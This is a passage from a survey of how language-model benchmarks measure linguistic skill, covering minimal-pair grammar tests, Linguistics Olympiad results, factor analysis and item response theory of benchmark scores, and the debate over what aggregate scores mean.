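Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on new items from the programs that generated the test. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average.

They compared two ways of scoring these answers. Giving credit only for fully correct answers raised the model's average from 11.7% to 16.1%, and giving partial credit raised it to 20.4%. For a request to write *T* words, an answer with *L* words earned

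*R* = max(0, 1 − |*L* − *T*| / *T*),

so a 36-word answer to a request for 40 words earned 0.9.

| Task | Before training | After training with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Count a word in a text | 23.90 | 49.90 |
| Count words, or write an exact number | 4.87 | 27.22 |
| Count a component | 20.57 | 32.25 |
| Split a unit or put it together | 17.25 | 26.23 |
| Read a grid | 3.18 | 11.52 |
| Restore disguised text | 4.03 | 3.57 |
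| Reorder words | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The tokenizer stayed the same, so it cannot have been the only reason for the low initial scores. Instructions to reason step by step also helped some models without changing their tokenizers, raising the average score of OpenAI's 2024 model o1-mini from 24.6% to 37.3%. The gains from training may partly reflect familiarity with the question format, since the training and test items came from the same programs.

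Reordering did not improve at all. One reason may be that, even under partial credit, an answer earned nothing unless it contained exactly the right words, so a model that kept dropping words received no useful feedback. Zhao and colleagues still present one of the trained model's reorderings as a sign of deeper understanding. But that reordering breaks both rules of the task, because it has nine Chinese characters instead of the original's ten and leaves 的 next to 其, as in the original.

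### Choosing the grammatical sentence

The standard way to test a model's grammar is with minimal pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one small respect, which makes one of them ungrammatical. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 generated pairs for each of 67 contrasts in English. A model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

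Unlike CoLA, BLiMP tests a model without training it on labelled sentences, so its scores reflect what the model learned in pretraining. It also reports a score for each grammatical phenomenon. The table shows some of these scores for GPT-2, the best model in the study.

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6 | 97.5 |
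| Determiners and nouns | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subjects and verbs | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Words like "ever" | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3 | 86.6 |
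| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 67 contrasts | | | 81.5 | 88.6 |

An island is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. In the example, "which" belongs with "bikes" and cannot move to the front without it. GPT-2's average of 81.5% does not show that it was about as good as people at agreement but 14 points worse on islands.

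Scores also varied within a phenomenon. GPT-2 scored 22 points lower when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake". Warstadt and colleagues therefore warn against treating a good score on one phenomenon as proof of human-like knowledge. The human scores are based on individual judgements, but the majority judgement of 20 raters matched the intended answer for 96.4% of the pairs checked.

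Recent models do much better on some of these contrasts. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests words like "anymore", which is fine in "She does not drink milk anymore" but not in "She drinks milk anymore". It contains more than 12,000 pairs in 33 languages, mostly made from natural sentences. All twelve multilingual models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, got between 98.1% and 99.1% of the 212 English pairs right. In Dutch, they scored between 75.7% and 95.8%. A model that knows where "anymore" may appear can still misjudge what a negated sentence entails, so these results do not show that the problems with negation in NLI are solved.

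Grammar tests designed for English can miss important features of other languages. Warstadt and colleagues left out non-existent forms such as "breaked", which some models could not process. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a test for Tatar, points out that the same restriction leaves out a central part of Tatar grammar, including vowel harmony, where the vowels of an ending must match those of the stem. Leading multilingual models did no better than guessing on the benchmark's "island" pairs, but these pairs turned out to test where question words go rather than islands. Overall, small models trained on Tatar ranked far above the leading multilingual models.

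People also need to check the pairs. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that three large language models missed most of the pairs that people rejected. The pairs the models flagged tended to be hard for language models even when people considered them sound. Removing the flagged pairs therefore makes the test easier without making it much more accurate. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian test, instead uses about ten hand-written pairs per construction, but a single pair then changes a construction's score by about 10 points.

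### Explaining the grammar

A model can prefer grammatical sentences without being able to describe their grammar. In *Speaking of Language*, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) use the term "metalanguage" for language about language, and note that language teaching and law both depend on reasoning about it. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes earlier work in which models answered questions about meaning better than ones that required grammatical analysis.

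Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, asked models to analyze language as linguists do. In a 2025 revision, they tested four models on 30 new items for each of four tasks. Three graduate students in linguistics graded the answers by majority vote.

| Task | o1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a tree for each reading of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
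| Draw a tree of phrases nested inside phrases of the same type | 87% | about 36% |
| Show in a tree where a moved word came from | 93% | 20% to 27% |
| State where a sound rule applies | 63% | below 14% |

"Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that she wanted a woman expelled or that she wanted a plaster cast out. All four models said the sentence was ambiguous, but only o1 drew syntax trees that showed why, so a yes/no question would not have distinguished it from the others. Every sentence in this task was ambiguous, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score for recognising ambiguity.

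The mistakes in the trees were often basic. For "When do you think she will arrive?", a correct tree shows that "when" belongs with "arrive". Llama 3.1's tree repeated and reordered the words, giving "do will arrive she when think will arrive she you". But o1 correctly added another nested clause to a sentence that most readers would struggle with. It turned "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented" into "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented."

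For the sound rules, each model was given 40 words of an invented language and had to find a pattern, such as consonants like *f* and *s* doubling between vowels. The researchers put spaces between the characters so that each was more likely to be a separate token, which had helped in a pilot study. Three of the models still could not identify where the rules applied, so their main problem was probably not that tokenization hid the spelling. Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1 did better because it reasons before answering, but the models also differed in other ways.

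### The 2026 Linguistics Olympiad

Stronger evidence about recent models comes from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few examples. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the five problems from the 2026 individual contest before they were published. The problems covered spelling in Yup'ik, colour words in Yélî Dnye, sentence structure in Iquito, family terms in Sakurabiat and verb forms in Komnzo. Members of the official jury graded the answers and explanations of five systems by the rules they use for students.

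Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 out of 100, enough for a gold medal and fourth place among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. Four mid-size open models together scored only 20.3, even though the researchers chose the best answer among them for each task. An honourable mention required 35.3. Earlier studies had consistently found that even leading reasoning models did poorly on such puzzles.

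Prior knowledge of the languages does not seem to explain the success. When Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and background information, Claude Opus 4.8's automatic score fell only from 60.1 to 57.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

The medal-winning models still had specific weaknesses. Leading models averaged only about 28.5% when translating from English into Komnzo, and even those that translated well in the other direction did poorly. None of the models the jury graded identified the Komnzo element *-a-*, which appears in sentences about the less recent past. Gemini gave a wrong account of how Yélî Dnye forms colour words, then gave the correct one when asked about it directly in a later question. The models were prompted to give a separate explanation for each question, which may have encouraged such contradictions.

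Scoring only the final answers hid some of these differences. The automatic measure ranked the five systems in the same order as the jury, but the three weakest scored 12 to 14 points higher on it, partly because it did not count their poor explanations. The two strongest scored about 4 points lower than they did with the jury, which also gave credit for correct analysis in the written explanations.

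## Statistical studies of whether scores share one underlying ability

A model with a high average score can fail badly at one skill, but the average is still informative because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, including quite different ones. Researchers have used methods from intelligence testing to measure how strong this tendency is, and their results are the best argument for aggregate scores. But these methods compare models with each other, so they cannot detect a weakness that all the models share.

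### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from correlations. Two tests have a correlation of 1 if the models' scores on them fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if the scores have no linear relation. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) calculated the correlations among 12 tests for 591 models. The table uses three of these tests: the pronoun problems of WinoGrande, questions on US history passages, and the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K. The last two columns show a simple factor analysis of these three alone.

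| Test | Correlation with WinoGrande | Correlation with US history | Correlation with GSM8K | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | – | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 92% |
| US history | 0.89 | – | 0.67 | 0.93 | 86% |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.67 | – | 0.72 | 52% |

Suppose that the tests have only one thing in common, a general ability that some models have more of than others. Each test then has a loading λ, which is its correlation with that ability, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The three correlations are enough to work out the loadings. For WinoGrande,

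λ² = (0.89 × 0.69) / 0.67 ≈ 0.92,

so λ is about 0.96. The squared loading is the share of the variance in a test's scores, meaning the differences between models, that the general ability accounts for. Its average over the three tests is 77%.

Three unknown loadings can usually fit three correlations exactly, so this example does not show that a single ability exists. A fourth test makes it possible to check. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a description, correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande and 0.58 with GSM8K. Its loading would have to be 0.99 to match the first correlation and 0.80 to match the second, so HellaSwag and WinoGrande must share something besides the general ability.

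Ilić and Gignac also found that one factor alone fitted the data from all 12 tests poorly, so they added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and allowed for three pairs of very similar tests. The general factor still explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of human intelligence. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, and their mean was 0.73, higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 usually found in people.

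The researchers caution that their 12 tests covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test, which may have inflated the general factor. Three of the tests were collections of knowledge questions, and scores on them correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the 12 tested spelling or text editing.

### How much one number explains

Other researchers have found much the same pattern with different models and tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed models from the GPT-3 era in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used open models that had not been trained to follow instructions in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) published a more recent analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*.

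| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% by one component, about 97% by three |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |

These percentages are only roughly comparable. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, including variance that belongs to a single test. The percentages also depend on the choice of tests, since similar tests produce a stronger common factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor in data from the Hugging Face leaderboard.

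Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Ilić in which one factor explained 85% of performance on the GLUE leaderboard and the Open LLM Leaderboard. This fits Zhang and Hardt's finding that GLUE's tasks rank systems in much the same order.

A single number can also predict scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so many of the models had never taken the same tests. They assumed that a model with capability *C* gets this score on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

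score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The scale is arbitrary, so they fixed it by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this simple formula accounted for 81% of the variance on average. Capability also closely tracked a measure from outside the 38 benchmarks, how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. A buyer who knows only a model's capability number can therefore make a good guess at how it will do on many ordinary benchmarks.

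Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and some of their prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

Burnell and colleagues, whose results bear more directly on language skills, interpreted their three factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). BoolQ, one of SuperGLUE's tasks, had a loading of 0.72 on comprehension. BLiMP, in which models choose the grammatical sentence, had a loading of only 0.03 on comprehension but 0.80 on language modelling. The two factors correlated at 0.43, so how well a model answers questions about a passage only moderately predicts its grammar score.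 Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. The evidence is limited because the study had only 29 models for 27 tests and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly.

### A common ability or just bigger models?

Scores can rise together without depending on the same ability. Among schoolchildren, for example, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Model size could similarly raise scores across benchmarks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in statistical studies of benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size.

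To separate the two, Kearns built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some measurement error. When Kearns fitted it to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks not used in the fitting more accurately than an approach like that of Ruan and colleagues.

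The number of parameters only partly explains general ability. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the two correlated at 0.54, which means that parameter count accounts for about 29% of the variance. Training computation, which also depends on the amount of training text, explains more within a family of models built in the same way. Ruan and colleagues found that its logarithm explained more than 90% of the variance in their first component within such a family.

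Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* discusses whether the general dimension is "deep", meaning that a single underlying ability governs performance, or "contingent", as it could be if developers work on many skills at once. The "Claudiness" of the title is a second, weaker dimension that separates models good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics from those with the opposite profile.

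Whether scores share one underlying ability affects what a high average implies about an untested skill. If they do, a model with a high average should also do well on a test of that skill. If scores instead rise together because developers add computation and training data for the skills they care about, a skill that benefits from neither could lag behind.

### NLI benchmarks and larger models

By 2024, developers had almost stopped reporting NLI scores for new large language models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether NLI benchmarks could still distinguish between such models, using SNLI, MNLI, HANS, ANLI and αNLI. Annotators wrote the hypotheses in ANLI (Adversarial NLI) to fool strong models of the time. In αNLI, a model reads two observations and picks the more plausible explanation for them.

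They tested six base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. Three were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three were from the French company Mistral. Without solved examples, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. A single example helped a great deal, and improvement levelled off at around ten.

Larger models then clearly outscored smaller ones on every benchmark except αNLI, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama already scored about 85% and the largest model did no better. No model exceeded 70% on ANLI, which left plenty of room for improvement. NLI benchmarks could therefore still rank the base models of 2024.

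Models sometimes score well because they have seen the test items in training. To check for this, Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models whose training text they could search. They marked test items that shared strings of eight tokens with that text and compared scores with and without those items. The overlap had almost no effect on scores. Many premises came from public sources, so finding one in the training text does not mean the model had seen the hypothesis or label. The check is only indirect evidence about the six released models, because it did not examine their training data.

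The researchers also read 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama got wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one item, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The answer key gives the label "contradiction", and the model chose "neutral". Of the 100 people who judged it for ChaosNLI, 31 agreed with the model.

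This suggests that most of the model's remaining errors on MNLI were debatable, but it does not rule out a specific weakness. If 7% of all its errors were clear mistakes, a random sample of 40 errors would still contain none of them about one time in 18 (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.055). For a model that gets 90% of the 9,815 items right, that 7% is about 69 items, which could include every example of a rare construction. The printed examples also come from ChaosNLI, which collected items that annotators had already disagreed about. If many of the other errors came from there too, we would expect to find ambiguity.

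### Item response theory

The studies so far mostly use a model's total score on each benchmark. Item response theory (IRT) starts from the answers to individual questions and estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

*p* = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

Here β is the question's difficulty, and γ is the chance that a very weak model gets it right by guessing. The discrimination, α, is how sharply the question separates models with ability just below β from those just above it.

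Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, estimated a difficulty of −1.87 for one of the easiest MNLI items. The premise warns someone that "you're going to be in trouble if you don't get busy". The hypothesis is that the boss will fire them if he sees them slacking off, and the label is neutral, because the trouble could be of another kind. Assume a guessing rate of one third and a discrimination of 1. A model of average ability (θ = 0) then has this chance of getting it right:

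1/3 + (2/3) / (1 + e^(−1.87)) ≈ 0.91.

A model with an ability of 1 has a 96% chance of answering correctly, and a model with an ability of 2 has a 99% chance. The question can help to identify a very weak model, but it hardly separates two strong ones. A question's usefulness therefore depends on which model is being tested, which is the idea behind *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). A question that is too hard for a weak model may still help to measure a strong one.

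Vania and colleagues applied the method to 29 English datasets, including six of SuperGLUE's tasks. They saved 18 encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, at five stages of training each, which gave 90 sets of answers. For every item, they calculated how steeply the chance of a correct answer rose with ability at the level of the best model. A steep rise means that a slightly better model would be noticeably more likely to answer correctly.

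SNLI, MNLI and SuperGLUE's CB had mostly flat curves, so they could no longer measure much progress among encoders of that generation. HellaSwag and two reading datasets, Quoref and MC-TACO, had the most room to measure further progress. Vania and colleagues wrote that the skills behind the saturated datasets were either largely solved or poorly isolated, for example because of artifacts, and did not conclude that models had mastered inference.

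The IRT difficulty estimates also need interpretation, because they identify which questions models tend to get wrong but not why. All of the 20 hardest BoolQ items had the answer "no", the less common answer, while 19 of the 20 easiest had the answer "yes". A weak model that usually answers "yes" would produce this pattern without using the passages.

### BenchMIRT: several abilities in one score

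The formula above gives each model a single ability. Multidimensional IRT allows several, and each question can depend on them to different degrees. With two abilities and no guessing, the probability of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ − *d*))),

where *d* reflects the question's difficulty. Suppose that α₁ and α₂ are both 1 and *d* is 0. A model with abilities of 2 and 0 has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and so does a model with abilities of 0 and 2. If a benchmark consists of such questions, two models with opposite strengths will get about the same score.

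*BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, September 2026) applies this method to 100 language models' answers to more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six benchmarks of general reasoning and ten of safety, but the program did not receive these labels. It found two main dimensions, which matched reasoning and safety, and found them again in every repeat of the analysis.

Most benchmarks measured roughly what their names suggest, but several measured more than one thing. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and developers usually count it as a safety benchmark. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what and avoid assumptions about age. BBQ scores depended much more on reasoning than on safety, so a model may score low partly because it misread the questions.

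Models that reasoned better scored lower on WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and chemistry. Ai2 scores the benchmark so that a model gets credit for refusing to give the dangerous information or for not knowing it. WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that a model should not refuse. Scores on the harmful requests mostly reflected safety, while scores on the harmless ones mostly reflected reasoning, a difference that a single average does not show.

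Ai2 does not consider these benchmarks necessarily flawed. The same analysis could show whether MNLI's negation items depend on a separate ability, but only if some models handle negation clearly better than expected from their other answers.

### A weakness that every model shares

All these methods need models to differ. The correlation between two tests is

*r* = covariance / (*s*₁ × *s*₂),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the scores, a measure of how much they vary. If every model scores zero on one of the tests, its standard deviation is 0 and so is the covariance. The formula becomes 0/0, and the test cannot be part of a factor analysis at all.

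More often, the questions that no model can answer are part of a larger test. For example, five questions on a 100-question test might require a skill that three models all lack, while the models perform differently on the other 95.

| Model | Right answers on the other 95 questions | Score if no model has the skill | Score if every model has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 57 | 62 |
| B | 76 | 76 | 81 |
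| C | 95 | 95 | 100 |

Factor analysis gives the same result whether all the models have a particular skill or none of them do. If having the skill adds five points to every model's score, the ranking of the models and the gaps between them stay the same, as do the standard deviation and the correlation with any other test. A general factor that explains 80% or even 100% of the variance is therefore no evidence that the models can do everything the test contains.

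Models that lack a skill may score 1% or 2% by luck instead of zero. If 100 questions test the skill and every model has a 1% chance on each, their scores will typically vary by about one point. That variation is noise, so on average it will not correlate with anything, and factor analysis will treat it as random error.

IRT has the same limit. If every model gets a question wrong, the data fit any sufficiently high difficulty and cannot show whether the question needs more of the usual ability or a different skill. Vania and colleagues note that such answers also leave the question's discrimination undetermined. In NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, every model failed about 16% of the items. Some of those items may have wrong labels, but someone would have to read them to find out.

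Scores on different tasks can correlate highly even when models fail almost completely on one of them. The table shows an example from SyntaxBench, the set of letter and string tasks described earlier. It compares five models' average scores on five of the tasks with their scores on the sixth, extracting the text between two character positions.

| Model | Average on the other five tasks | Extracting text by position |
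|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemma4-31B | 85.3 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 83.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82.8 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 77.7 | 0.0 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.93, though it comes mostly from GPT-OSS-20B, and five models are too few for a reliable estimate. The model with the highest average is also the best at extraction, but it still fails at extraction more than nine times out of ten. Correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so researchers also have to look at the scores themselves.

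When models do differ on a skill, statistics can help show that it is separate. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual puzzle test in which the model completes a grid of shapes. Scores on this test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average scores on standard benchmarks. With so few models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

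Including people among the test-takers can reveal a weakness that all the models share, because people's scores add variation that the models' scores lack. According to *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human*, a post on LessWrong, some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single scale of difficulty fits both. The post therefore extends the scale to four abilities.

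Haznitrama and colleagues also compared people and models on a memory game that involves searching boxes for hidden tokens. Eleven people given a record of their earlier moves averaged 0.98 out of 1. Several models given the same kind of record scored close to zero on the hardest version with images. Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, so it mainly had trouble using the information in the images.

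## The dispute over what a high score means

A model with a high average on one set of benchmarks will probably do well on similar ones. Researchers who accept much of the same evidence still disagree about whether that average also measures language understanding, partly because they want benchmarks for different purposes.

### The museum that claimed to hold everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can represent a general ability such as "language understanding". Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, where a door labelled "Everything Else" leads to the world outside. They think GLUE and the image benchmark ImageNet have the same problem as the museum, because each is a finite collection that particular people put together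 but is reputed to cover more than any collection could.

Raji and colleagues don't object to benchmarks for well-defined jobs. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began to compete on shared data, and a good score meant that a program did something people wanted done. Nobody needs a system that judges grammar, spots duplicate questions and resolves pronouns in the proportions GLUE happens to use. Those tasks matter only as signs of a broader ability, so Raji and colleagues would expect the designers to have chosen them systematically or from a theory of that ability. They found that the designers had mostly chosen tasks for convenience. They say GLUE's designers selected the tasks from 30 proposals, which actually describes the public call for SuperGLUE, but their point holds for both suites because GLUE's designers also started from existing datasets.

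The gaps they name include negation, which GLUE does cover in its separate diagnostic set, and pragmatics, which concerns what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They also object that the suites mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. Someone who has learned how "not" works can apply it in any text, but there is no limit to the facts a text might require. A single average cannot show which kind of knowledge a model lacks.

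One reply is that a finite test can support conclusions about things it does not contain, as a poll of a thousand voters does for millions. But pollsters draw voters at random from a known population, and nobody has a list of everything involved in understanding a language from which to draw test items. A better reply is that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on many others. This shows that averages are useful, which Raji and colleagues do not deny, but not that they measure general understanding, because the other benchmarks are also limited to particular tasks.

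For the same reason, adding more tasks would not satisfy these critics. They recommend testing specific skills, analyzing a system's errors, reporting results separately for different groups of people, and removing one part of a system to find out what it contributes.

### Repairing benchmarks one task at a time

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that benchmarking is broken but think researchers can repair it. Bowman had helped to design GLUE and SuperGLUE. They want a benchmark to show whether a model understands everyday text in one well-defined task, one variety of a language and one subject area, and they propose four criteria:

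- A clearly better score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task.
- The labels should be correct, and the benchmark should handle ambiguous items properly.
- The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
- The benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward them.

The first criterion, validity, requires test items that cover the full range of words and constructions in the chosen area. The items must also have few enough artifacts that a system needs the intended skills to approach human scores. A clear improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other sound test of the same task. Bowman and Dahl admit they know of no simple way to check validity.

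They illustrate the second criterion by asking whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some officials have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. A system trained on thousands of labels can learn which answer annotators usually give, and so outscore a person who reports an honest judgement. This adds to the problems with human baselines.

The third criterion becomes expensive as models improve. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes one error in twenty, the same share as going from 80% to 81%. Bowman and Dahl write that detecting the smaller improvement takes a hundred times as much test data. That would follow from the size of the gap alone, but scores near 100% also vary less by chance. The usual formula for the standard error gives a ratio of

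(0.98 × 0.02 / 0.001²) / (0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01²) ≈ 12.

Large tests are expensive to build. Bowman and Dahl estimate that an NLI example takes at least a minute to write and that each label takes 45 seconds. With ten labels per example, 500,000 examples would take about 71,000 hours and cost over a million dollars at $15 an hour.

Some researchers prefer adversarial data collection, which keeps only the examples that an existing model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test made up of its own mistakes. If the existing model understands passive sentences but misinterprets "or", the filter will remove the passives and keep the sentences with "or". A new model with the opposite strengths will get a high score, although it may be no better overall. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent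 Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also describes a proof that when adversarial collection is repeated over many rounds, progress can stall after a few.

Supporters of adversarial data argue that it stays difficult, as ANLI did for the base models of 2024, and exposes failures that ordinary items miss. Bowman and Dahl accept adversarial competitions as an occasional supplement to a conventional benchmark, and expert-written test sets as a way to diagnose particular failures. They object to using either as the main measure of progress.

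Their own remedies combine crowdworkers with experts, who can add items where they see gaps, as in contrast sets. Paying writers a bonus for avoiding overused words improved the data in OCNLI, a Chinese inference dataset. For ambiguous sentences, a benchmark can test how well the model predicts what share of annotators chose each label.

Better data will not help if nobody looks at the results. SuperGLUE requires entrants to run the Winogender bias test before they can see their other test scores. Yet Bowman and Dahl found that most papers reporting SuperGLUE results left out the Winogender score. Papers could also leave out a separate score for negation or word order.

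Bowman and Dahl also concede a good deal to Raji and colleagues by limiting each benchmark to one task, language variety and subject area. A repaired MNLI would be a trustworthy test of inference in certain kinds of American English, but it would take separate evidence to show that a model with a high score has general understanding.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who wrote the study of multi-task benchmarks with Zhang, is more interested in why such a flawed method has worked so well. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the usual criticisms, including gaming, artifacts, bias and the exploitation of annotators, and accepts them all. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test sets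 away, but they put them online and competed on the same items for years.

In Hardt's account, benchmarks get the order of the models right. The image dataset CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in only ten classes, but popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy, by contrast, does not carry over even between similar datasets. The publisher's description of Hardt's new book, *Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, therefore presents rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

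On Hardt's view, DeBERTa's score of 89.9 on SuperGLUE is good evidence that it was better than BERT, but poor evidence that it understood English as well as people do. Ranking models this way offers little help with fine-grained weaknesses, because a skill that every model lacks does not affect their order. Models can also rank differently on a narrower skill. Copies of BERT with almost the same MNLI score differed widely on examples that swapped subject and object.

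Hardt himself says that the stable rankings of the ImageNet period do not extend to today's multi-task benchmarks. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, so one model may have seen more material like the test than another. He recommends fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. GLUE's entrants did roughly this in 2019, which makes their rankings easier to interpret than those of many prompted models. A more varied set of tasks also makes the overall ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model.

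Evaluators may also fail to keep up with the models. Developers can use one model to grade another, but such judges give their own answers higher scores. Statistical methods can correct this bias using some human labels, but when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

*He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026) sums up Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". The interview's introduction credits ImageNet with starting the deep learning revolution in 2012, when a neural network easily beat other methods of classifying images.

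Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford thinks that critics and defenders often talk past each other. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo says both are right because they have different uses of a score in mind. A benchmark can guide research, like a compass, without certifying that a system is ready for use. A researcher choosing between two training methods may need only a reliable ranking. A hospital that wants a model to summarise drug leaflets needs to know how often the model will miss a "not", which a ranking does not show.

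### A review of 445 benchmarks

These arguments rest on a few famous examples. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the design of language-model benchmarks more broadly. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, of which 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini screened out irrelevant papers, which left 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

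Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. About 41% of all the papers therefore gave a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522). About half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, 32.4% compared models with people, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. In a check of 46 papers, two reviewers agreed only moderately, with an average of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so these percentages are approximate.

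Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear definition, but no separate scores for reading and reasoning |
| Measure nothing else | Also requires arithmetic, which a calculator could handle |
| Choose representative items | Varied and checked by people, but without reworded versions of the questions |
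| Admit the limits of reused data | All questions are new |
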